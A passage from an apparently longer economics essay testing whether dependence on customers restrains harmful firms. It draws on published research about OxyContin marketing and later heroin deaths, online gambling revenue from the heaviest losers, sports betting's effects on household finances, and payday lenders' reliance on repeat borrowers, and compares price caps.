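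The new pill's effect on deaths was also disappointing. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin. In 2019 William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began climbing in the month after the change. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more heroin death. In 2021 Powell and Pacula found that deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers mixed into heroin, also grew faster in the same states.

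Some of these people did leave Purdue, but for a more dangerous supplier. Purdue was not necessarily wrong to replace the old pill, because a tablet that is harder to misuse may have kept other people from becoming addicted. But the new tablet would have helped much more if Purdue had introduced it before so many people depended on the drug.

### Pain relief and the size of the death toll

Purdue's defenders point out that many patients were in serious pain. Doctors began prescribing more opioids in the early 1990s because they had been undertreating pain, according to *From Opioid Pain Management to Opioid Crisis in the USA*. The same article cites an estimate that at most 11 per cent of chronic pain patients on opioids met the criteria for a substance abuse disorder. Alpert and colleagues did not measure how much pain OxyContin relieved. The drug may have left many patients better off,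 even though it ruined the lives of others.

The FDA's approval also gave doctors a good reason to think OxyContin was safe enough to prescribe. The approval is a weaker defence of Purdue's marketing, because the FDA scientist who reviewed the drug in 1995 advised that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion", and Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 over how it had described the drug's risks.

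Purdue's other defence is that its drug caused few of the deaths. Purdue Pharma (2019) said that Massachusetts had failed to show that its conduct caused the harm. It also said that most overdoses came from heroin and illegally obtained fentanyl, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Billionaire Family Behind OxyContin Explored Profiting Off People Addicted To Opioids*. That was true by then, as prescription opioids accounted for only 27 per cent of the 49,860 opioid deaths in 2019, according to the review *Opioids and Chronic Pain*. The review also cites a finding that 78 per cent of OxyContin users entering addiction treatment had never had a medical prescription for it. Similarly, in McKinsey's insurance data, only 4 per cent of overdoses and new addiction diagnoses between 2012 and 2016 involved people who had recently received OxyContin.

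But these figures leave out people who started on OxyContin and later switched to heroin. They also do not rule out that Purdue harmed people who took somebody else's pills. After an operation or injury, patients take on average only a third of the opioids they receive, and can sell or give away the rest. Purdue earned as much from those pills as from any others, because somebody had paid for them. People who took them without a prescription were third parties, so they had no purchases from Purdue to stop.

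Alpert and colleagues compare groups of states and estimate that those without triplicate forms would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths if they had used them. Their estimate that OxyContin explains 79 per cent of the rise in overdose deaths since 1996 is much less certain, because it requires extrapolating to a country with no OxyContin.

In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, Kaestner (2023) argues that even the comparison between states is largely uninformative about OxyContin. He accepts that its marketing caused some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. Other companies marketed opioids too, and the triplicate rules applied to many of their products. If those companies also avoided triplicate states, Alpert and colleagues have attributed to Purdue some deaths caused by its competitors' marketing. In their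 2021 paper, they found that prescriptions for other oxycodone products began to differ between triplicate and other states only after OxyContin's launch, which they attributed to Purdue's promotion of opioids in general. The timing fits their explanation well, but it cannot separate Purdue's influence from that of companies that followed its example.

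## Gambling revenue and the people who lose most

Gambling companies earn what their customers lose, so customers who lose control of their betting become more valuable to them. The fourth of the five steps from harm to lost revenue therefore fails, because a harmed gambler brings in less money only after running out of cash and credit or managing to stop.

Operators don't earn most of their revenue from the many customers who lose a few pounds a month. If they did, they could still afford to protect the people who lose most.

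### How much the heaviest gamblers supply

The best figures come from Britain, where seven large online operators gave researchers customer records from July 2018 to June 2019. Forrest and McHale (2022), in *Patterns of Play*, analysed 139,152 accounts, a random sample they chose themselves to represent 10.23 million. The seven operators took about 85 per cent of Britain's regulated online betting revenue but had only 37.5 per cent of online gaming (slots, casino games and bingo).

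An operator's revenue, or gross gambling yield, is what customers stake minus the winnings it pays back. Stakes are much larger than losses because a gambler can win £10 and bet it again. The operators kept 8.7 per cent of the money staked on betting and 4.2 per cent of the money staked on gaming. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) ranked the users of each product by their total stakes over the year, then calculated how much revenue the top groups supplied.

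| Product | Revenue from top 1% of users | From top 5% | From top 20% | Yearly stakes needed to be in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gambling | 37.4% | 66.9% | 89.2% | £70,176 |
| All betting | 36.4% | 66.7% | 89.0% | £30,493 |
| Slots | 40.7% | 69.9% | 90.4% | £89,408 |
| Virtual casino games | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.7% | £65,743 |
| Bingo | 34.2% | 61.4% | 82.8% | £3,399 |

The bottom half of accounts supplied about 0.5 per cent of revenue. Other industries also depend on their highest-spending customers, but less heavily. Forrest and McHale cite research on 339 American companies, where the top fifth of customers accounted for 67 per cent of sales on average.

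A high share does not necessarily mean large losses. Staking about £65 a week was enough to put someone in the top 1 per cent of bingo players, while the top 1 per cent of slots players staked at least £1,700 a week.

Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by stakes because some customers win. They found that 23 per cent of betting accounts finished that year ahead. Other customers' losses have to cover those winnings before the operator earns anything, so a ranking by losses would attribute more than 100 per cent of revenue to the heaviest losers. In a 2021 study of a Canadian online casino, Deng, Lesch and Clark avoided this by counting winners as if they had lost nothing. They found that the top fifth's share was 91.8 per cent over a year, but only about 80 per cent over a single month, because a month is too short to distinguish regular gamblers from occasional ones.

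### Problem gamblers' share of revenue

Many heavy gamblers can afford their losses. Account records don't show who has a gambling problem, so researchers use questionnaires about behaviour such as borrowing to gamble or failing to stop. A problem gambler scores above a set threshold, and an at-risk gambler has a lower but still worrying score. In 2025, 2.4 per cent of adults scored as problem gamblers on the questionnaire used by Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission.

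The *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024), which covered more than 5,200 adults in Connecticut, found that problem gamblers were 1.8 per cent of adults but supplied 21.5 per cent of the revenue from legal gambling. They supplied 12.4 per cent of revenue from lotteries, 36.6 per cent from physical casinos and 51.0 per cent from sports betting.

CT Mirror (2024) gave a much higher figure from the same research, nearly 71 per cent, because it included at-risk gamblers, who were another 4.9 per cent of adults. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports 90 per cent, which also includes people who are only at risk.

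Almost a third of Connecticut's adults had not gambled in the past year, so the 6.7 per cent of adults who were problem or at-risk gamblers made up about 10 per cent of gamblers. That makes the Connecticut result less surprising, since the top 10 per cent of British online accounts supplied 79 per cent of revenue.

Surveys also have serious weaknesses. Only 12 per cent of the people approached in Connecticut responded, and gamblers remember their losses badly. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 514 customers of an Australian betting site. Only 4.1 per cent of them reported their result for the past thirty days to within 10 per cent of the true figure. The count also depends on the questionnaire. According to the State of Connecticut (2024), a different questionnaire classed 1.4 per cent of adults as problem gamblers. Account records avoid these errors, but a person who gambles heavily with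 four companies may look like four moderate customers.

In a Finnish survey, problem gamblers were 2.8 per cent of the sample and accounted for 18.8 per cent of spending, according to the review *Gambling consumption and harm*. That share is close to Connecticut's overall figure, so a fifth of revenue is a reasonable estimate for problem gamblers across all products. But only 29 per cent of the heaviest spenders in the Finnish survey were problem gamblers. Connecticut's figure of 51 per cent for sports betting is less reliable, because only about a tenth of the adults surveyed had bet on sports.

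### Debt, savings and missed payments

Naomi Muggleton and colleagues studied the harm using bank records, which don't rely on anyone's memory. Their 2021 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered up to 6.5 million customers of a British bank over as long as seven years. People who gambled a larger share of their income were more likely to miss mortgage payments, take out payday loans and later become unemployed. The heaviest gamblers were about a third more likely to die during the study. These are correlations, and some people may gamble more because they are already in trouble.

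People deep in debt can still be very profitable customers. *Gambling among indebted individuals* examined the bank transactions of Finnish gamblers with debts. Half of them deposited no more than about €2,000 in a year, but the top 5 per cent lost an average of €77,422 each. Those 650 people accounted for 54 per cent of the group's losses.

The spread of legal sports betting in the United States gives better evidence that gambling causes financial trouble. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban in 2018, and states then legalised betting at different times. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, tracked the transactions of 230,171 households. They compared changes in household finances in states that legalised online betting with changes over the same period in states that had not yet legalised it.

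Households in the legalising states put about 14 per cent less into investments such as shares. They did not cut back on lotteries or other online gambling, so the new bets came largely out of savings. Households already short of money ran up $368 more in credit card debt than better-off households did, about 8 per cent of the average balance. They also overdrew their bank accounts more often. In a 2026 revision, Baker and colleagues say the effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings.

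Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, studied credit reports instead. Their most alarming early result, reported by Front Office Sports, was that bankruptcies rose by as much as 25 to 30 per cent in states with online betting, about four years after legalisation. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science* still mentions more bankruptcies but gives no percentage. It reports that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points when a state allowed any sports betting, but by about 12 points when a state with in-person betting added online betting.

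The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because a 12-point fall in the average credit score is hard to explain by betting alone. The average covers everyone with a credit report, including people who never bet. If one person in ten bet online, bettors' scores would have to fall by about 120 points on average to produce it, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850, and many bettors would have to be in severe financial trouble.

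The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found similar harm. Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026) reports that legalisation raised spending at online sportsbooks roughly tenfold. About 3 per cent of people took up betting, and the share of the whole population seriously behind on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points. CBS News reports a 10-point rise among the new bettors, which follows if they account for the whole increase.

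The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group, told Fortune that earlier research had found no significant link between physical casinos and outcomes such as bankruptcy. Another industry body said the pandemic could have distorted the new results. But the pandemic affected every state, so comparing states that legalised at different times removes much of its effect. Three research teams using different records also found harm, which makes it unlikely that the whole finding is an error.

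The harm from gambling does not necessarily fall on the same people in proportion to what they spend. Forrest and McHale found that British operators drew their revenue fairly evenly from richer and poorer areas. But Clark (2024) describes American research finding that legal online gambling increased irresponsible gambling more among people with lower incomes, for whom the same loss is harder to bear.

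### What protecting the heaviest losers would cost

An operator with 1,000 accounts and the same average loss per account as the seven British operators, £275 a year, would have annual revenue of £275,000. If the top 5 per cent of accounts supplied 66.9 per cent of that, those 50 customers would lose about £184,000 in total, or £3,680 each, and the other 950 would lose about £96 each.

Now suppose the operator caps each customer's losses at £1,000 a year. Even if all 50 lose the full £1,000, they bring in only £50,000. The operator gives up about £134,000, nearly half its revenue, and would need about 1,400 more ordinary customers to replace it. If it used to make a profit of 20 per cent of revenue, or £55,000, it would now lose money unless it cut its costs sharply.

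Protection would cost less if the operator limited only the people it was harming. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research that found that 7 to 12 per cent of people who gambled above low-risk limits had experienced harm. If six of the 50 had been harmed, limiting them to £1,000 each would cost the operator about £16,000, or 6 per cent of revenue. But if problem gamblers supplied 21.5 per cent of revenue, as in Connecticut, losing all their business would cost £59,000, slightly more than the operator's profit.

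### Rewarding losers and limiting winners

Operators have often courted their heaviest customers with VIP schemes, which offer bonuses, free bets, hospitality and sometimes a personal account manager. In January 2020 the *Guardian* reported Gambling Commission figures showing that one British operator took 83 per cent of its deposits from the 2 per cent of customers in its scheme. Some of those customers could no doubt afford it, but bonuses for heavy gambling also encourage people in trouble to keep going. The Commission later brought in rules to discourage operators from using VIP status in this way.

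By contrast, betting sites often restrict or cut off customers who win too often, as Baker and colleagues note. The British records show why a bookmaker might do this. Forrest and McHale found that the accounts with the highest stakes, which together placed 1 per cent of all the money bet, supplied only 0.01 per cent of betting revenue, because these bettors were skilled or well informed enough to almost break even.

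Restricting winners also shows that operators can limit individual accounts when doing so is profitable. They could use the same records to find customers whose losses grow every month. Operators would find it harder to judge whether someone can afford to lose £500 than whether they are good at picking horses, because they don't see customers' incomes, but they can ask customers what they earn.

### Whether operators want customers who last

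Gambling companies can reasonably reply that a bankrupt customer stops bringing in revenue. An operator may prefer someone who gambles within their means for twenty years to someone who loses everything in two.

The formula for customer value shows when this is true. For simplicity, this example counts the customer's losses as profit, ignores deaths and uses a discount rate of 8 per cent. Someone who loses £3,680 a year, with a 50 per cent yearly chance of stopping, is worth 3,680 / (0.08 + 0.50), or about £6,300. If a £1,000 yearly limit on losses cut the chance of stopping to 10 per cent, the customer would be worth 1,000 / (0.08 + 0.10), or about £5,600, so the operator would make more without the limit. But a £2,000 limit with the same effect on the chance of stopping would raise the customer's value to about £11,100. An operator can therefore profit from limiting losses so that customers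 stay longer, although the most profitable limit may be far more than the customer can afford.

If operators believed that limits would make their heaviest losers more valuable, we would expect them to press those customers to set limits low enough to matter. In Britain, Forrest and McHale found that 21.5 per cent of account-holders set or changed a deposit limit during the year. But more than a third of these limits would hardly ever stop anyone, because they allowed deposits equivalent to over £50,000 a month, and some ran into the millions.

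Only 2.5 per cent of customers took a time-out, a break of less than six months, and 2.3 per cent excluded themselves for longer. Among customers who lost more than £2,000, who were among the most likely to need a time-out, 23.4 per cent took one. Gamblers can choose whether to use these tools, but British operators must offer them to keep their licences, so the tools are weak evidence of what operators would do on their own.

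How operators used their own tracking systems is a better test, although the regulator expected them to act here too. They contacted 3.9 per cent of customers with a safer-gambling message, usually an email. The systems seem to have picked suitable people, because those customers lost an average of £2,184 over the year. But 64.5 per cent of customers who lost more than £2,000 were not contacted, and fewer than one in a hundred got a phone call. Most of these customers may have been gambling safely, as Forrest and McHale point out, and some may have reassured the operator in an earlier year. Still, an email costs almost nothing, and they were among the top 3 per cent of customers by losses.

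Messages to customers can reduce gambling. In a randomised trial at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned operator, customers who received personalised feedback gambled less than those who did not. But Bournemouth University reports that more than half of players have never used any safer-gambling tool. The head of an American industry group told Fortune that people ignore these tools because they wrongly think the tools are only for problem gamblers.

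British operators later gave up some of their most lucrative business. The Gambling Commission said in 2023 that one large company had cut high-spending customers' share of its income from 19 to 5 per cent in three years. Operators' revenue fell by about 16 per cent even though they had more active accounts and took more bets. Forrest and McHale suggest that operators were responding to tougher enforcement, including £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, and to the prospect of stricter rules. If so, they gave up this revenue because of government pressure rather than a loss of customers.

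### Sports betting and prediction markets in 2026

American sportsbooks have grown even as public opinion of sports betting has worsened. Their revenue rose from $441 million in 2018 to more than $16.6 billion in 2025, according to Fortune. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) reports that the share of adults who call legal sports betting bad for society rose from 34 per cent in 2022 to 43 per cent in 2025. Most adults don't bet on sports, so they can't hurt sportsbooks by taking their business away, though they can vote.

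Americans can now also bet on sports through prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where customers trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses. Brooklyn Eagle (2026) cites figures from Semafor showing that monthly trading on the two sites grew from $2 billion in early 2025 to nearly $50 billion in June 2026. These figures are the total amount traded, including on elections and other events, so they cannot be compared directly with sportsbooks' revenue.

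A prediction market that makes its money from trading fees has different incentives from a bookmaker. Suppose two people bet $50 each on opposite sides of a match, and the market charges each of them $1. It earns $2 whoever wins, so it has no reason to ban a customer for winning. But with the same fee on each trade, it earns 500 times as much from someone who trades 500 times a year as from someone who trades once, whether or not the frequent trader can afford it. Professional traders take part only if they expect other customers to lose to them.

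Kalshi says its contracts are financial products under federal law and so are not subject to state gambling rules. A New York court ruled against its sports contracts, and the company is appealing. If it wins, people on a state's self-exclusion list may still be able to bet on the same games through an exchange.

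## Payday loans and repeat borrowing

Payday lending is a good test of whether competition protects customers. Borrowers choose the loan, pay for it with their own money, and find out within weeks whether they can repay it. They also have many lenders to choose from. Flannery and Samolyk (2005), in *Payday Lending*, cite an estimate that the United States had 10,000 payday loan shops in 2000 and 22,000 in 2004. If firms ever win customers by harming them less than their rivals do (the last of the five steps from harm to lost revenue), they should do it here. But unlike with cigarettes, economists still disagree about whether payday loans harm customers at all.

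### One $300 loan

A two-week loan of $300 usually carries a $45 fee, which is 15 per cent for 14 days, or 391 per cent a year (0.15 × 365 / 14). A borrower who repays on time may still have made a sensible choice. If the alternative was to overdraw a bank account twice at $25 a time, the loan was cheaper.

A borrower who takes out a two-week, $300 loan with a $45 fee and renews it eight times has paid $405 in fees (9 × $45) after 18 weeks and still owes the original $300.

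These fees grow by a fixed $45 with each renewal, unless the borrower takes out a new loan to pay the old fee. Liberty Street Economics' *Reframing the Debate about Payday Lending* (2015) makes this point in reply to critics, who often say that the fees spiral. But the lender still earns nine times as much from a borrower who renews eight times as from one who repays on time.

The lender needs the borrower to stay solvent for a while. If the borrower defaults on the first loan, the lender loses $300. But even if the borrower never repays the $300, seven fees bring in $315, which covers the loss, not counting running costs.

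### Who pays the fees

In *CFPB Data Point*, Burke, Lanning and colleagues (2014) analysed more than 12 million loans that payday shops in 30 states had made in 2011 and 2012. They found that borrowers renewed 82 per cent of the loans, meaning that they rolled the loan over or borrowed again within 14 days of repaying it.

Most people who started borrowing did not borrow for long. In 36 per cent of new loan sequences, the borrower repaid the first loan without renewing it. Only 22 per cent of sequences ran to seven or more loans, but these contained 62 per cent of all loans. Sequences of ten or more loans made up 15 per cent of all sequences and contained half of all loans. Lenders collect a fee on every loan, so roughly half of their fee revenue came from these longest sequences. By the seventh loan, a typical borrower has paid more in fees than the sum borrowed, as a CFPB press release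 (2014) noted.

Few borrowers paid off the debt gradually. In more than 80 per cent of sequences with more than one loan, the last loan was at least as large as the first. Some people on low fixed incomes borrowed almost continuously. Among new borrowers with monthly incomes, most of whom received government benefits such as disability payments, 22 per cent averaged at least one loan per pay period. These figures may understate repeat borrowing, because Burke and colleagues could not see whether a customer also borrowed from another company.

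### High prices and ordinary profits

Payday lenders don't seem to be extremely profitable, even though they charge 391 per cent a year. Flannery and Samolyk obtained accounts for 2002 to 2004 for a random sample of 300 shops from each of two large lenders. The table shows the averages for shops that had been open at least four years.

| | Average per shop per year |
|---|---|
| Loans made | 8,743 |
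| Revenue | $349,000 |
| Running costs, including unpaid loans | $194,000 |
| Share of head office and interest costs | about $57,000 |
| Profit before tax | about $98,000 |

These shops took in about $40 per loan and kept about $11. Younger shops lost about $3 per loan on average, and both companies were opening shops quickly, so their overall profits were lower than the table suggests. Unpaid loans made up only about a fifth of an older shop's running costs, much less than wages and premises.

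Later work on lenders' accounts and share prices supports the same conclusion. In Credit Slips' *Are Payday Loans as Profitable as We Think?* (2008), the economist Paige Skiba wrote that her research with Jeremy Tobacman found that payday lenders' returns were close to those of ordinary financial firms. According to American Banker's *Evidence Backing Payday Lenders' Risk Argument*, Skiba and Tobacman calculated that interest of 7,295 per cent a year produced a return on equity of only 10 per cent. That interest rate is equivalent to a fee of $18 per $100, compounded every two weeks for a year.

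Ordinary profits show only that lenders' owners aren't keeping much of the money. Defenders of the industry also take them as a sign that the price is fair, but borrowers pay $45 whether it goes to shareholders or to a landlord. Leslie Parrish of the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against payday loans, told American Banker that the profit margins were irrelevant and called payday lending a "very inefficient business model".

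Flannery and Samolyk also found that repeat borrowers were no more profitable per loan than other borrowers, so lenders depend on the number of loans rather than on who takes them out. Repeat borrowers take out most of those loans. If the average older shop lost half its loans, the share Burke and colleagues found in sequences of ten or more, its revenue would fall by about $174,000. It would save about $20,000 on unpaid loans but would still have to pay its staff and rent, so a profit of $98,000 would become a loss of about $56,000. Flannery and Samolyk conclude that the industry could survive with fewer frequent borrowers, but would be smaller. A single lender that turned those borrowers away would have to close shops while its rivals stayed open.

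### Why more shops need not mean cheaper loans

In payday lending, new shops can keep opening until costs have risen to meet the price. Economists usually expect competition to push prices down towards costs instead.

Flannery and Samolyk found that most shops charged close to the legal maximum, and that borrowers seemed to care more about a convenient location than about the fee. If so, a lender gains little by cutting its fee and more by opening another branch. Each new branch takes business from the others, leaving every shop with fewer loans to cover its rent.

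Suppose people in a town take out 60,000 payday loans a year. Each shop costs $210,000 a year to run, loses $5 per loan to defaults and charges $40 per loan, all of which is close to the averages above. With five shops, each makes 12,000 loans and earns a profit of $210,000, which attracts new lenders. With ten shops, each makes 6,000 loans and breaks even, but borrowers still pay $40. Five shops could have covered their costs by charging $22.50 per loan, although busier shops would probably need more staff.

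On Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a shop that only breaks even also has little reason to protect its reputation.

There is some evidence that competition lowers prices. *Determinants of Short-term Consumer Lending Interest Rates* (Evans 2012) found that it reduced average rates in Utah. Liberty Street Economics cites a study in which each additional lender per 1,000 residents was associated with a fee about $4 lower, compared with an average of about $55. But in a neighbourhood of 10,000 people, that increase would mean ten more lenders. In the later years of the same study, fees drifted up towards the legal limit. Liberty Street Economics attributes this to the limits rather than to weak competition, but lenders competing hard on price would have stayed below them.

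A cheaper rival is more likely to be a company that doesn't need shops. Earned wage access apps, for example, let workers collect some of their earned wages before payday, often for a small fee or a tip. Suppose an app charges $4 to provide $100 a week early. A worker who did this every week would pay $208 over the year, an annual rate of 208 per cent, while keeping a $100 payday loan going would cost $390. The app would pass the fifth step, since customers could switch to something that harms them less. But the company behind it would have the same incentive as a payday lender to encourage repeat use, because a weekly user brings in 52 times as much as someone who needs a single advance. Each advance also makes the next pay packet smaller, so the worker may need another.

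### Whether the loans leave borrowers worse off

Someone who pays $405 in fees may still be better off than someone whose landlord evicts them because they are $300 short. The "big question", as Caskey (2010) called it, is whether payday lenders relieve their customers' financial troubles or make them worse. Economists have tried to answer it by comparing people who could easily get payday loans with similar people who couldn't.

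Melzer's 2011 paper, *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, found substantial harm from access to payday loans. It studies families in Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which all prohibited the loans, and compares those who lived near a state that allowed them with those farther from the border. Among families with incomes of $15,000 to $50,000, having lenders nearby increased the number who had difficulty paying their mortgage, rent or utility bills by 25 per cent. It had no effect on families whose incomes made them unlikely to use payday loans. Counties near the border were also similar to other counties before the loans became available on the other side. Both findings make it less likely that something else about border areas explains the result. But the survey did not record who borrowed, and 25 per cent is a surprisingly large effect if only a minority of families crossed a state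 line for a loan.

Payday loans seem to have helped people after natural disasters in California. Morse (2011), in *Payday lenders*, found that a disaster led to 4.5 extra foreclosures per 1,000 homes, and that having payday lenders nearby prevented 1.0 to 1.3 of them. The lenders made no difference after disasters that homeowners' insurance covered, which suggests that the loans helped by providing cash people urgently needed. Morse and Melzer could both be right, because a loan that saves a house after a flood may do harm in an ordinary month. Morse cautions that not all payday loans are for emergencies.

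Evidence from the US Air Force comes closer to an experiment, because the Air Force assigns people to bases mainly according to its own needs, and state law then determines whether they can borrow from payday lenders nearby. *In Harm's Way?* (Carrell and Zinman, 2014) found that access to the loans worsened job performance, especially among inexperienced and financially unsophisticated airmen. Their 2008 working paper estimated that access raised the share of airmen ineligible to re-enlist by 1.1 percentage points, or 3.9 per cent.

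The US Army assigns soldiers in a similar way, but *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Carter and Skimmyhorn 2017) reached a different conclusion. It compared soldiers in states with different laws, soldiers whose access to payday loans changed, and soldiers before and after a national limit on the cost of loans to military families. The Cato Institute's *Are Payday Loans Harmful?* quotes its finding of "few adverse effects" by any of these methods, even in dozens of subgroups. The Air Force result may therefore not hold for the rest of the military, let alone for civilians.

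In July 2007 Oregon capped the price of small loans at about $10 per $100 borrowed and set a minimum term of 31 days. The number of licensed payday loan shops in the state fell from 346 at the end of 2006 to 82 by September 2008. *Restricting consumer credit access* (Zinman 2010) compared payday borrowers in Oregon with those in neighbouring Washington, which kept its old rules. Oregon's borrowers partly switched to overdrafts and late payment of bills. Five months after the change, they were also more likely to report at least one of unemployment, a recent decline in their finances, or an expected decline. This evidence is weak because only 6 per cent of the sampled customers completed the first survey and only 400 people answered both. Payday lenders funded the organisation that paid for the survey, though Zinman says the organisation had no editorial control.

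Zinman and Melzer also measured harm against different benchmarks. Oregon's borrowers lost a loan they already relied on, so Zinman measured how they fared after dealings with lenders broke down, which Mohseni calls the disagreement point. Melzer's comparison is closer to the no-interaction baseline, because the families far from the border had never had easy access to payday loans. Borrowers may suffer when a lender leaves town even if they would have been better off had it never opened.

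A fourth approach uses lenders' decisions about whom to reject. Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman (2012) matched first-time applicants at one large lender with their credit records. In their 2015 paper, they compared applicants who scored just above the lender's approval cut-off with those just below it, and found that the loans had almost no effect on credit scores or other measures of financial health. Liberty Street Economics argues that borrowers' credit scores would fall if payday loans caused serious trouble. This comparison could miss such trouble, though, because applicants' scores were already very low, rejected applicants could try another lender, and credit records often leave out late rent and utility bills, where Melzer found harm.

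Recent evidence on the wider market is also discouraging for critics of expensive credit. Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found in *Less for You, More for Me* that after three states capped interest rates, the riskiest borrowers owed about 17 per cent less but were no less likely to be behind on their payments.

The average effect of payday loans is probably much smaller than either side of the debate suggests. But the loans could still do a good deal of harm to people who borrow for months, if their losses are roughly offset in the average by the gains of people who borrow once in an emergency.

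### How well borrowers predict their own borrowing

Long sequences of loans are less worrying if borrowers expect them. Someone who knows that a $300 loan will probably cost $405 in fees may have a good reason to take it, but someone who expects to pay $45 has made an expensive mistake.

In early 2019, Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman surveyed 1,205 customers in 41 Indiana shops belonging to a large payday lender. They asked how likely the customers were to borrow again within eight weeks, then checked the answers against records of their later loans. They published the research in 2022 as *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, and J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* also describes it.

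Customers' predictions were close to correct on average. Those who received no reward put their chance of borrowing again at 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of them did. But customers who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, so borrowers seem to learn how the loans work mainly by taking them out and paying for them.

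Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people borrowed more than they wanted to. They offered some customers $100 if they took out no more payday loans for eight weeks, and asked them to choose between this offer and various guaranteed sums. Customers expected the $100 to reduce their chance of borrowing again to 50 per cent, but it fell only to 70 per cent, so even experienced borrowers were bad at predicting how they would respond to a new incentive.

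Their choices still showed that they wanted help to stop. On these figures, a customer expected a 30 per cent chance of staying free of payday loans without the offer and a 50 per cent chance with it. Someone with perfect self-control should value the offer at more than $30, because they would have a 30 per cent chance of collecting the money without changing anything, but at less than $50, because going without a loan is inconvenient. A reasonable guess is about $40. Customers valued the offer about 30 per cent more highly than people with perfect self-control would, which on this guess is about $52. That is more than the $50 they expected to receive on average, so they were in effect willing to pay for a reason not to borrow. When asked directly, 54 per cent said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday loans, and only 10 per cent did not want any.

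In Allcott and colleagues' model, banning payday loans or tightening the limit on their size could make borrowers worse off, because most borrowers know roughly what to expect. But borrowers gain from a rule that makes them wait 30 days after three loans in a row, because it pushes them to repay sooner, as many of them want to. The length of the wait probably matters a lot. Burke and colleagues found that in states that made borrowers wait about a day between loans, people renewed within 14 days almost as often as in other states.

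Other research on borrowers' expectations is mixed. Liberty Street Economics reports a study in which 61 per cent of borrowers predicted to within two weeks when they would be out of debt, and the others were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But when Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse showed borrowers in 2011 how the fees on repeated loans add up, people borrowed 11 per cent less over the next four months, evidently because some of them hadn't worked out the total themselves.

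Any lender could give its customers this information for almost nothing. But if the average older shop in Flannery and Samolyk's sample made 11 per cent fewer loans, it would lose about $34,000 a year, or a third of its profit. It could not expect to win many customers from its rivals, because the people it persuaded would borrow less rather than switch lenders. Heidhues and colleagues' model of deceptive products predicts that firms in markets like this will not inform customers.

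### If the lenders' defenders are right

If most borrowers understand what the loans will cost and are better off with them, payday lending does little harm, so it is no evidence that needing customers fails to restrain firms. It is not good evidence of restraint either, because a lender can be useful to its customers without ever having given up profit to protect them, and lenders kept charging the legal maximum where they could.

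If the defenders of payday lending are wrong, it is in some ways a more serious problem than cigarettes for the claim that needing customers restrains harmful firms. The lenders sold no addictive drug and stated their fees openly. Their customers could see the cost within weeks and could choose from thousands of other shops. Competition would have led the shops to spend borrowers' fees on rent and wages without making the loans much less harmful.

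The defenders of payday lending are probably right about many experienced borrowers and about people facing a real emergency. They are least convincing about new borrowers, who badly underestimate how long they will keep borrowing. Lenders have a financial reason not to correct that mistake.

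## What reduced the harm in the four industries

Most payday lenders charged close to the legal maximum, so governments could make the loans cheaper by lowering it. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), capped the price of payday loans in January 2015.

### Caps on the price of payday loans

Under the British cap, a lender can charge at most 0.8 per cent of the loan per day and £15 for missed payments, and its total charges cannot exceed the sum borrowed. A £300 loan repaid on time after two weeks therefore costs at most £33.60. The limit on total charges matters more to people who cannot repay. A lender charging the full daily rate reaches that limit after 125 days, and then earns nothing more by keeping the borrower in debt.

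FCA (2017) reported that the cost of a typical loan had fallen from over £100 to about £60, which saved 760,000 borrowers £150 million a year, or roughly £200 each. The default rate in 2016 was about a third of what it had been in 2014. The FCA was judging its own policy, and it had also restricted renewals and tightened checks on borrowers in 2014, so the price cap may explain only part of the improvement. But the charity Citizens Advice also said that the number of people asking it for help with payday debt had more than halved, according to Credit Connect's *FCA keeps payday loan price cap in place until 2020*.

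The FCA expected about 160,000 people a year to lose access to payday loans, but later concluded that people who were turned down did not generally appear to be harmed, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA feedback statement on high cost credit* (2017). But the debt charity StepChange found in *Payday loans* that, after being refused a loan, many of its clients fell behind on household bills or other debts, or turned to relatives and friends for money. These clients already had debt problems, so they probably fared worse than most people who were refused.

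Several US states have gone much further and capped loan charges at 36 per cent a year. Under that cap, a two-week loan of $300 earns the lender about $4. The older shops in Flannery and Samolyk's sample spent about $29 on each loan, so the cap in practice bans payday loan shops.

Between 2010 and 2020, voters in Montana, South Dakota, Colorado and Nebraska approved these caps, each time with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Most voters have never taken out a payday loan, so they lose nothing if the shops close. Many borrowers, however, dislike the caps. After Illinois introduced a 36 per cent cap in 2021, the economists Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller found that lenders made over a third fewer loans to people with poor credit scores. Of the borrowers they surveyed, 79 per cent wanted the option of returning to their old lender.

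The British cap looks like the better design, because it removed most of the profit from long-running debts and still left some lenders in business.

### Limits on stakes and prescriptions

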